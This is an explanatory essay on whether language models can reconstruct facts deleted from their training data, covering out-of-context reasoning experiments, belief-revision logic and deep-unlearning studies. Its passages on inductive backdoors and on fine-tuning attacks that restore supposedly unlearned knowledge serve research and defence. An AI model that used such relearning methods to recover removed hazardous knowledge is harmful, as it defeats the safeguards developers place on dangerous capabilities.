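In experiments, language models have inferred facts that none of their training documents stated, when thousands of those documents gave evidence about the same hidden fact. They did much worse when they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, unless they could write out the steps. But the training text or the prompt always contained positive evidence of the hidden fact, so these experiments don't show whether a model can infer something from its absence alone.

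### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a developer can keep a fact from a model by deleting every statement of it from the training data. For example, if the developer removed all instructions for making a pathogen, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures might still imply part of those instructions.

In 2024, researchers studied this question with harmless puzzles. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on thousands of short documents that each gave a little evidence about a hidden value but never stated it. Then they asked the models for the value and asked other questions that depended on it. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning or seeing the training documents again.

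The best-known puzzle used code names for five cities: Paris ("City 50337"), São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, usually a known city such as Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just copy the answer from a nearby city. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorised.

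A single distance narrows the city's location to a circle on the globe. The places 16,900 kilometres from Sydney form one circle, and those 11,800 kilometres from Santiago form another. The circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance or a compass direction shows which point is right. The model also has to know where Paris is to name the city at that point, and it learned this in its original training.

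The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 documents. On average, the copies named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the questions about these cities.

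A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city because Paris is famous. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the models gave each city's name when asked about the other codes. The models gave the right city clearly more often than that. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the models with GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. They also put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

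However, every prompt in training and testing contained a large hint. It described the model as working for a GPS company that gives real cities code numbers. This indicated that there was a name to find, and a model with a gap in its knowledge would not have that information.

### Results on the other tasks

The researchers ran five tasks in all:

| Task | What each training document gives | What the model has to infer | Result |
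|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction from a coded city | Which city it is | GPT-3.5 right 56% of the time, GPT-4 better |
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | GPT-4 good at telling biased coins from fair ones, GPT-3.5 unable to; both poor at the exact bias |
| Functions | Usually one input and output of a named function | Its formula | GPT-3.5 right on most simple formulas, weak on ones like 3x + 2; GPT-4 not tested |
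| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions they are | Above the baseline but poor |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each | GPT-3.5 gave the right values 80% probability, GPT-4 did better |

The coin task shows how much scattered evidence a model can combine. An ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% accuracy. When asked which kind of coin they had seen, all the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned further. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could correctly identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

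Inference of this kind was unreliable. GPT-3.5 gave the correct formula for x − 1 about 65% of the time but never did so for x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It also struggled to combine two functions it had inferred, even after practising on other functions. Results were worst on the mixture task, where the hidden functions had no names. This suggests that a model would have trouble filling a real gap, since a careful filter also removes the target's name.

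The city's familiarity also mattered. GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul" when the hidden city was Ankara, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. They therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment.

According to the abstract, the ability is especially unreliable when smaller models have to learn complex structures. GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5, but the two may differ in more than size. The researchers tested Llama 3, an open model from Meta, only on the parity task, where the 8-billion-parameter version gave the hidden values more accurately than the 70-billion-parameter version. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the harder inferences that would matter for safety. The tested models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do.

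### Inferring something the model already knows

Later experiments found similar effects without a code name to decode. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the telegraph as an important recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 harmless details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single detail identifies him, but the model adopted his persona.

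*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* offers a simple account of many such results. Fine-tuning had in effect added the same set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations for every input. This pushed the model towards a general concept, which helped with the training task and also changed its answers on related subjects. Training a steering vector directly, without the usual fine-tuning, produced the same kind of effect.

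If the city task works this way, it is a poor analogy for a successful removal. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on many texts about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and a code number. A model whose knowledge of Neptune has been removed has no concept of Neptune to be pushed towards, so it would have to build one from more general concepts, such as planets, orbits and gravity.

The function task gives some reason to think a model could do this. GPT-3.5 also learned formulas such as x + 883, which it had probably rarely seen, though it knew about addition and the number 883. Le Verrier's planet was likewise a familiar kind of object with an unfamiliar orbit and mass. General relativity would be much harder to reconstruct because it needed concepts that Newton's theory doesn't contain.

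A model that makes such inferences will also make false ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that models draw conclusions by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other. In tests on five language models, the same mechanism produced correct conclusions when the concepts were causally related and false ones when they weren't. A model that had learned to associate irregular orbits with unseen planets might correctly infer Neptune from the motion of Uranus, but also infer Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, from the motion of Mercury.

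### Two facts that models fail to combine

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reported much more negative results. The researchers invented people with names like ReverentDawn and gave them birth years between 1991 and 2010. They fine-tuned models on facts about these people until the models could recall more than 90% of the facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. For example, if one person was born in 2000 and another was born in the same year as the first, when was the second person born?

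The main model was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. These are its scores on the three simplest tasks, in per cent:

| Facts to combine | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years, to tell whether they match | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| One birth year and a "same year" link, to give another birth year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two "same year" links, to infer a third | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

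The model could evidently do the reasoning, but not with facts it had learned only in training. The result was the same in three harder versions and in four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text never raised a score more than three points above guessing. Models did slightly better at transferring birth years from English to nine other languages, averaging 9.6% against 5% for guessing.

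Hu and colleagues point out that they could not afford to test larger models. But model size doesn't explain why their results differ so much from those of Treutlein and colleagues, because Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters failed in Hu's tests and beat the baseline on Treutlein's parity task.

The training text probably explains more of the difference. In the city task, a model that works out that City 50337 is Paris can predict about 5,000 training documents better, so training rewards the inference. In the birth-year task, inferring the third fact doesn't help the model predict any of the training text. A model is therefore more likely to work out a missing fact if doing so would help it predict a lot of the remaining text.

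It also seems to matter where the facts come from. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models facts about invented couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a place called Showing. For 450 other couples, the models had also seen answers to questions that combined two such facts. But when asked where Russ's spouse was born, without writing out any steps, they did no better than chance. Even GPT-4o, which is much larger than any model Hu and colleagues tested, failed.

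The researchers then changed one of the two facts to a real one. They taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had already learned from its original training who created Scala. Across 17 sets of similar questions, it answered about 20% correctly without writing out its reasoning. When asked directly for the real fact, it was right only about 65% of the time, so it could not have scored much higher than 65% on the combined questions.

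Experiments with two invented facts may underestimate what a filtered model could combine, because everything the model retains comes from its original training. However, success with two real facts can be misleading, because the model may have read them together or memorised the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 could combine even two invented facts to some extent if they had appeared in the same training document. In the Neptune case, a history of astronomy would very likely discuss the motion of Uranus and the law of gravity on the same page.

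### From an effect back to its cause

Le Verrier reasoned from an effect to an unknown cause, which is called *abduction*. If A would produce B, and B has happened, then A is a plausible explanation, though B could have had another cause. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can do this with explanations it learned in training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then showed the model a conversation in which the replies attributed to it followed one of the habits, and asked the model for its name.

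GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. The high starting rate makes the 84% less impressive. GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to identify any of the chatbots from their replies.

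In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models in rounds to use more words beginning with vowels. A GPT-4o previously trained on text about Axolotl took four rounds to reach an average of 50% such words, while one without that earlier training took seven. For several rounds, the first model also called itself Axolotl more often than before the vowel training, but the effect later faded.

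The result falls between the other two sets of findings. The model connected an effect with a cause it had only read about, but did so reliably for only one of three chatbots. It was also choosing between causes described in its training text, which the Neptune model could not do.

### Answering at once and reasoning in writing

Most of these experiments prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. Current models often write at length before they answer, which can make a large difference. Balesni and colleagues' models did no better than chance on questions about the invented couples when they had to answer immediately, but did well when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay and then say where Hay was born.

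A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. To answer the question in one pass, it has to find Russ's spouse in an early layer and use the result to look up her birthplace in a later one. If the network stores the birthplace in a layer before the one where it finds the spouse, it can't look up the birthplace in that pass. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training facts about spouses into the lower layers and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They suspect that the network represents "Hay" in one way when it is an answer and in another when it is the subject of a question. Once the model has written "Hay", it can read it back in at the first layer like any other word.

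*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), in its review of earlier studies, describes a lasting gap between recalling facts and combining them. Models often find the linking item but then don't use it in the higher layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, identifies the number of layers as the main limit on reasoning without written steps. A model that writes out its steps can take many more of them, because it passes through all its layers again for every token.

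Writing out its reasoning also helps a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that this brings out facts the model otherwise almost never produces, even for simple questions that need no reasoning. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes, and the rest comes from recalling related facts that lead it to the right one. Models don't make full use of this by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open model trained to reason, to think step by step improved its recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of trivia questions. Further training on such questions could also improve recall.

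For a filtered model, this means a test that requires immediate answers could make the removal look safer than it is. The Neptune model could hardly calculate a planet's mass in a single pass, but it could work the mass out from Triton's orbit by writing out each step. Even the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in the city task might have done better this way. It could predict distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres, so it could have written down several distances and worked out which location fit them.

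Written reasoning doesn't help if the model can't recall the facts it needs. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write out the relevant facts before answering. Its score for comparing two birth years rose to 93.5%, but its scores on the two tasks that involved "same year" links stayed close to chance because it never recalled the right link. The model may also invent facts, and *Thinking to Recall* found that false intermediate steps make a false answer more likely. For example, if the Neptune model wrote that Triton orbits Uranus, it would explain away one of its best clues.

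The two kinds of reasoning also differ in what a developer can see. If a model works out a removed fact in writing, the developer can read the steps and may be able to stop the model, although written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. If the model infers the fact during training, as GPT-3.5 apparently did with Paris, the developer has no written steps to read.

### Evidence that is there and evidence that is not

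All these experiments supplied positive evidence: distances from the hidden city, flips of the hidden coin, or replies in the hidden chatbot's style. A removal leaves some marks of this kind, but it leaves others that consist only of something missing. The Neptune example has both:

| Mark | What the model still has | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Triton's orbit | A distance and a period, which give the planet's mass | The city task, where numbers identify an unnamed place |
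| Uranus's motion | Positions that the known planets don't fully explain | The chatbot task, where the model has to find a cause |
| The short list | Seven planets, with nothing to say there should be more | None |

Triton's orbit is good evidence of the missing planet, but the model has only two numbers about it, whereas the city task had thousands of documents about each city. A model can easily memorise two numbers without inferring anything from them. It would probably work out that the planet exists only if someone asked what Triton orbits and let it reason in writing.

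Old observations of Uranus could fill many documents, and a model could predict them slightly better by assuming an unseen planet. But the irregularities in Uranus's position amounted to only about a thirtieth of a degree by the 1840s. GPT-3.5's distances in the city task were typically off by a few per cent, and a model that imprecise would not detect such small irregularities. It would more likely learn about them from a sentence that mentions them.

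The short list is different because training adjusts a model only on text that exists, so nothing penalises the model for leaving out an eighth planet. If every list ends with Uranus, the model predicts the text better by learning that lists of planets end there, and it becomes more confident that there are seven. If another document gives the total as eight, the model again has positive evidence, because that total conflicts with the lists.

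People can sometimes infer a missing item from a list, but they need a pattern with an empty place in it. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict several unknown elements, including germanium, and estimated their properties from those of their neighbours. A list of seven planets has no such gap. Bode's law suggested where the next planet might be, but it did not require one to exist.

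Researchers could adapt the city task to test whether a model can infer what is missing. They could give code numbers to every capital in South America except one, train a model on the distances as before, and ask it which capital has no code. Training a second model with a different capital left out would show whether the first model's answer was only a guess. This would still be easier than finding Neptune, because the model would already have learned the missing capital's name.

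## How much else must be removed with a fact?

To remove a fact so that nobody can work it out again, a developer usually has to remove other facts too, because the first one may follow from them. The number depends mostly on how many separate ways there are to derive it. A stranger's birthday can be removed on its own, but removing all knowledge of a planet would mean removing much of astronomy as well. Logicians studied this problem before language models existed, and the difficulties they described have also appeared in experiments on models.

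### Giving up a conclusion

Suppose that someone believes three sentences:

- **p:** Uranus strays from its computed path.
- **If p then q:** If Uranus strays from its computed path, there is a planet beyond it.
- **q:** There is a planet beyond Uranus.

To stop believing q, this person can't just cross out the third sentence, because the first two imply it. They also have to give up either p, the observation, or "if p then q", the inference from it, and logic doesn't determine which. If they drop p, they no longer think there is anything odd about Uranus, but if they drop "if p then q", they still do and need another explanation for it.

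In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out what became the standard theory of such changes, called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked on changes in legal codes, where the same problem comes up because repealing a rule changes nothing if other rules still imply it.

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows logically from it, known as its *deductive closure*. One objection is that nobody draws every conclusion from what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's reply that K contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it.

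Giving up q is a *contraction*, written K ÷ q. It starts from the *remainders*, the parts of K that don't imply q but would if any other member of K were added. If we ignore further consequences, the example has two remainders, one containing only p and the other only "if p then q". A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the person keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. The person loses as little as possible if the function picks one remainder, but loses all three beliefs if it picks both, because the two share nothing.

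Logic alone can't determine which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, which is roughly how useful they are for explaining things and for further inquiry. A person would then normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. In the Neptune case, the developer would keep the law of gravity and delete the old records of Uranus.

### Cutting every route to the target

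The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed another method, *kernel contraction*, in 1994. It starts with a list of beliefs that need not include everything they imply. A *kernel* is a group of beliefs on the list that together imply the target, but no longer do if any one of them is dropped. The method deletes at least one belief from every kernel.

Suppose the list also includes "Triton is a moon farther out than Uranus" and "every moon orbits a planet at about its own distance from the Sun". The list now has three kernels: q itself, the pair about Uranus's path, and the pair about moons. Removing q takes at least three deletions, one from each kernel, and there are four ways to choose them. Another independent pair would raise this to four deletions and eight ways. If two kernels shared a sentence, such as the law of gravity, deleting it would break both, but a sentence that appears in several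 kernels probably supports a lot of other knowledge.

Hansson's method also avoids the most disputed part of AGM, the *recovery* postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ q) + q.

This means that someone who gives up q and later accepts it again gets back every belief they started with. It holds because the contracted set keeps the sentence "if q, then x" for every belief x in K. For example, someone who had stopped believing in a planet beyond Uranus would still believe that if there is one, it has 17 times the mass of the Earth and a moon called Triton.

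The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which recovery seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source later says that she did. According to recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

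A developer would consider recovery a serious fault in a model, even when it seems natural in a person, because a user could bring back the whole description by mentioning that there is a planet beyond Uranus. With Hansson's method, a reader whose list contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" removes both sentences when giving up the belief that she had a child. Later hearing that she had a child restores neither sentence.

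Logicians have also tried to avoid recovery while keeping AGM's closed sets. One attempt, severe withdrawal, has the odd result that giving up one belief can force a scholar to give up an unrelated one. She might have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* to stop believing that her car is parked outside, or the other way round. The encyclopedia's July 2026 revision still describes finding a plausible alternative as an open problem.

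### Removing a word but keeping what it describes

Contraction gives up claims and leaves the vocabulary alone. A developer might instead want the model to lose a concept, so that it has no way of talking about Neptune at all. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter defined an operation of this kind, *forgetting*, in 1994. To forget a statement q from a theory T, one writes the theory once with q replaced by "true" and once with q replaced by "false", and joins the two with "or":

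forget(T, q) = T[q/true] ∨ T[q/false].

A theory about some animal might have two sentences: if it is a whale, it is a mammal, and if it is a mammal, it breathes air. To forget "it is a mammal", we simplify the theory twice, once assuming that statement is true and once assuming it is false, and join the results with "or". If it is true, the first sentence holds automatically and the second reduces to "it breathes air". If it is false, the second holds automatically and the first reduces to "it is not a whale". The result, "it breathes air or it is not a whale", no longer mentions mammals but still means that if the animal is a whale, it breathes air.

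In 2017, James Delgrande gave a more general account, in which forgetting a word means keeping exactly those consequences of a theory that can be stated without it. This removes much less than the word "forgetting" suggests. Forgetting the name "Neptune" from "Neptune is a planet beyond Uranus, and Triton orbits it" leaves "there is a planet beyond Uranus, and Triton orbits it". A token filter that cut only the planet's name would have a similar effect on an ideal reader, who would lose only the name.

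Evert Beth proved in 1953 that a theory's other words are enough to define a missing one exactly when the theory already fixes what the missing word applies to. A theory fixes this if no two situations that fit it could agree on everything else and differ on that word. A theory of family relationships fixes who is a grandmother once it is clear who is female and who is whose parent, so one can define a grandmother as the mother of a parent. If a theory includes the claim that Neptune is the only planet beyond Uranus, one can define "Neptune" as "the planet beyond Uranus."

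The theorem also gives a way to show that a term can't be rebuilt from the others. Two contact lists could agree on every name and city but give different phone numbers for the same person, so phone numbers can't be defined in terms of names and cities. A developer could similarly ask whether the facts targeted for removal could have been different while everything the model retains stayed the same.

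The answer would only be a guide. Beth's theorem applies to theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", but a language model's knowledge is less precise than such a theory and not always consistent. Even if a definition exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

### Why a missing term is worth reinventing

William Craig proved another result in 1953 that seems at first to make removal easy. If a machine can list all the consequences of a theory, then one can drop any chosen terms and still write axioms with exactly the same consequences in the remaining vocabulary. In the proof, the machine lists the consequences that don't use the unwanted terms. The first becomes an axiom as it stands, the second is written twice, joined by "and", the third is written three times, and so on. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one counts the repetitions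 and runs the machine that far down the list.

Nobody would want to use such a theory, because it is essentially a list of its own conclusions. A theory of astronomy without Neptune could still give the correct position of Uranus for every night, but each position would be a separate sentence with nothing connecting it to the others. If the theory includes Neptune, an astronomer can calculate its effect on Uranus for any night from one number for Neptune's mass and six for its orbit.

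Carl Hempel discussed the philosophical consequences in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Scientists use terms such as "electron" for things they can't observe directly. These terms seem unnecessary whether or not they connect observations. If they do, scientists could state the connections directly and drop the terms. If they don't, scientists have no reason to keep them.

Hempel thought this argument overlooked one use of theories, which is to make predictions that don't follow strictly from the evidence. His example was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30°C. If the theory consists only of sentences of the form "if something is white phosphorus, it smells of garlic", removing the term "white phosphorus" leaves nothing, because no sentence links the smell to the fire directly. But a chemist who still has the term can guess that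 a substance is white phosphorus because it smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine, and keep it cool so that it doesn't catch fire.

Craig's theorem and Hempel's reply suggest why a removed concept might come back. Someone who knows many scattered regularities but has no term for their common cause can make that knowledge shorter and more useful by inventing a term. Training may similarly lead a language model to re-form a removed concept if the concept would help it predict many of the retained texts, as working out the hidden cities helped Treutlein and colleagues' models.

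### Deep unlearning in invented families

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, brought the logical problem to language models. They gave the example of a model that has to unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone who gets those two facts out of it can deduce the third. (The rule they use ignores stepchildren.)

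In *deep unlearning*, the target must no longer follow from what the model retains. Let K be the facts that the model knows, U the facts that the method removes, and R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. If Ω(K, R) is everything that follows from K by those rules, then a method deeply unlearns a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

A removal is *minimal* if putting back any part of it would make the target deducible again. A target can have several minimal removals, just as there were four ways to remove the planet beyond Uranus. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. For more than half of the family facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal removals. Some targets required removing more than ten facts.

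The researchers fine-tuned four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on these families, then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. *Recall* was the share of the closest minimal removal that the method achieved, and *accuracy* was the share of the other facts that the model still knew. No method scored 0.8 or more on both for any model. The best result at high recall came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which knew only 77% of the other facts after losing at least 80% of the necessary ones.

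Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of accuracy, so the damage came from trying to remove the supporting facts as well. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. At high recall, the two Llama models treated with gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

The threshold of 0.8 was lenient, because a method that removes 80% or even 99% of the closest minimal set still leaves at least one way to deduce the target fact. The models tested were small, and the larger ones did better with three of the four methods, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

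### Cutting the cheapest facts

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that is meant to limit the damage by carefully choosing which facts to cut. The team tested it on two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. A model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

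The method first questions the model to find chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny. It also decodes the model's internal activations to find relevant characters who don't appear in its answers. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target. Finally, an algorithm finds the *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it, so the algorithm tends to remove facts the model is less confident of. This is close to Hansson's method with a weight on each sentence.

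The researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains as targets. Searching a reference map of the books, they found about 32 chains per target for Qwen and 28 for Gemma. They compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets and all their support, and the targets and the minimum cut. The table gives results for two of the five unlearning methods. The first number in each cell is a forgetting score, which ranges from 0 if the supporting chains are as strong as before to 1 if they are all broken. The second is the share of nearby facts outside the support on which the model's answer stayed the same.

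| Model and unlearning method | Targets only | Targets and all support | Targets and minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

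The minimum cut worked best in the second row. It broke most of the chains and changed 11% of the answers about nearby facts, while removing all the support changed 39%. On Gemma, it left most of the nearby facts intact but failed to break many of the chains.

Gemma's perfect score for forgetting after gradient ascent is not a success, because the questions about the books had an "Unknown" option, and a model that always chose it would get exactly 1 for forgetting and 0 for nearby facts. Gemma's score on a standard reasoning test also fell from 81% to zero. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell only from 76% to 74%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

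The forgetting score also has limits, because it measures how well the model remembers the supporting facts and doesn't show whether anyone could still infer the target from the facts it retains. Unlearning only the targets already scored 0.8 on Qwen, perhaps because some of the 100 targets support one another. Wang and colleagues can also cut only the chains they find, and for both models their search found fewer than the reference map contains.

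The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. The researchers suggest the search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets.

### Who was prime minister in 2020?

Both experiments used family relationships, where it is fairly clear which facts follow from which. For most knowledge, this is less clear. In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, slides for a talk, Hase asks what else should change if a developer removes the fact of who was UK prime minister in 2020. Should the model give a different number when asked how many men have held the office? Should it still be able to name the deputy prime minister that year? Neither fact clearly belongs in the forget set or the retain set.

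If the model still knows that Boris Johnson won the general election of December 2019 and resigned as prime minister in 2022, it can easily work out who held the office in between. Removing those facts as well would damage its knowledge of British politics, so a developer might reasonably decide to keep them. Hase calls the proper extent of such changes highly subjective. He argues that some work on editing models takes this into account but that, as far as he knows, work on unlearning does not.

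Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace the difficulty to a problem in the philosophy of belief revision. Denying a fact usually leaves many possibilities open. If the prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in several other places, and we would have little reason to prefer one. More radical changes are harder still. If the Moon were made of cheese, we would also have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

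Many links between facts are also probabilistic. In the paper's example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change a model's estimate of whether the species is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much. Deep unlearning counts a fact as gone when it no longer follows by a strict rule, but the model may still be able to guess it with 90% confidence. To cover such cases, a developer would have to decide how much confidence is acceptable and then remove evidence until the model's confidence falls below that level.

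To calculate how much an edit should change related facts, Hase and colleagues generated sentences about artificial people and places in which some facts made others more likely. For example, someone who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They trained a model from scratch on these sentences, edited single facts, and compared the model's probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. The edits carried over poorly to related facts, and the model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones.

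In this test, the model failed to carry a change through to related facts. This may help someone who wants to remove a fact, but if editing one fact leaves the related facts unchanged, they will continue to support the old answer.

### Removing everything that leads to a theorem

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a fact's support for a different purpose, to test whether AI systems can make discoveries. When a model proves a known theorem, it may only be repeating a proof from its training data. Yang suggests making the model unlearn the theorem together with its *forget-closure* and then asking it to prove the theorem again. A proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a proof) would check the result.

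The forget-closure includes the theorem in all its wordings, its proofs, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning from which someone could reconstruct it. A forget-closure contains what its target follows from, unlike a deductive closure, which contains what follows from a set of statements.

Yang's other example is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, an efficient way to search for a word in a text. The model would have to unlearn the algorithm, along with the explanations and code that go with it, then design an efficient search procedure that passes hidden tests. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

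Taken literally, the definition requires a forget-closure to include every route to the theorem. Since the theorem follows from the axioms, the forget-closure would have to include axioms too, and the model would have nothing to prove the theorem from. Yang avoids this by letting the model keep a chosen set of axioms and tools. But the outcome then depends heavily on what the experimenter chooses, because one lemma more or less may make the difference between a proof that takes two easy steps and one that takes years of work.

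A model that passed Yang's test would not have deeply unlearned the theorem, since it could still prove it from what it retained. For mathematics, deep unlearning seems close to impossible without ruining the model. Usually, a developer can at most ensure that any proof from the retained knowledge is long.

Current unlearning methods may not be good enough for the experiment because they can leave traces of the old proof in the weights. Yang proposes checks for this, but a retrained baseline would be safer.

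### Facts with no support

Removing some facts requires removing almost nothing else. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made up 785 names and gave each a random birth year, such as 1965 for Aidan Li. Because the years are random, nobody could work out one person's birth year from the others'. They confirmed this by training a model on four-fifths of the list and testing it on the rest. On questions with four options, a model that had never seen the names scored at most 31.2%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

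They used this property to test whether unlearning removes a fact or only hides it. They first taught a model all the birth years and then made it unlearn them. Next, they played an attacker who knows four-fifths of the birth years and fine-tuned the model on those. If the model also recovered the remaining fifth, those birth years must still have been in its weights, because the ones used for fine-tuning gave no clue to them.

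After two of the three unlearning methods, the model's score on the hidden facts was less than 35% of the original model's. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a score this low is close to guessing. The third method, representation misdirection, did much worse, and the attack recovered a large part of the knowledge the method was supposed to have removed.

An earlier version of the study reached the opposite conclusion. A few names had mistakenly appeared more than once with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the first two unlearning methods.

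The study doesn't show that isolated facts are easier to erase. Deeb and Roger ran the same test on the years of major 20th-century events, which are also hard to guess from one another. After every removal method, the attack restored at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. The main difference may be that the models had learned about real events in their original training and about the birthdays only through fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes changes that are easier to undo.

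The more links a fact has to other facts, the more has to be removed with it. The difficulty of erasing the fact itself seems to depend on other things, such as how the model learned it. A developer who wants to remove one person's birth year faces only that difficulty.

Real facts are rarely as isolated as the invented birthdays. One event in the study was Juan Carlos becoming king of Spain in 1975. A model that no longer stored that year could still infer it from the date of the dictator Francisco Franco's death, two days before Juan Carlos succeeded him.

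### How the cost grows

If the routes to a target have no facts in common, the developer has to cut at least one fact for each route. The total can grow much faster than the number of routes if the cut facts also follow from others. Suppose each fact has three separate routes to it. The developer cuts three facts to protect the target, nine to stop those three from being inferred again, and 27 to protect the nine. That makes 39 facts for one target after three rounds. In practice routes overlap, which lowers the number, but the facts that many routes share tend to be the ones a model most needs.

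Finding all the routes also becomes harder as their number grows, and if even one is missed, the fact can still be deduced. A developer with a 95% chance of finding each route, independently of the others, has an 86% chance of finding all three when there are three. With 30 routes, about the average for a Harry Potter target, the chance of finding them all falls to 21%.

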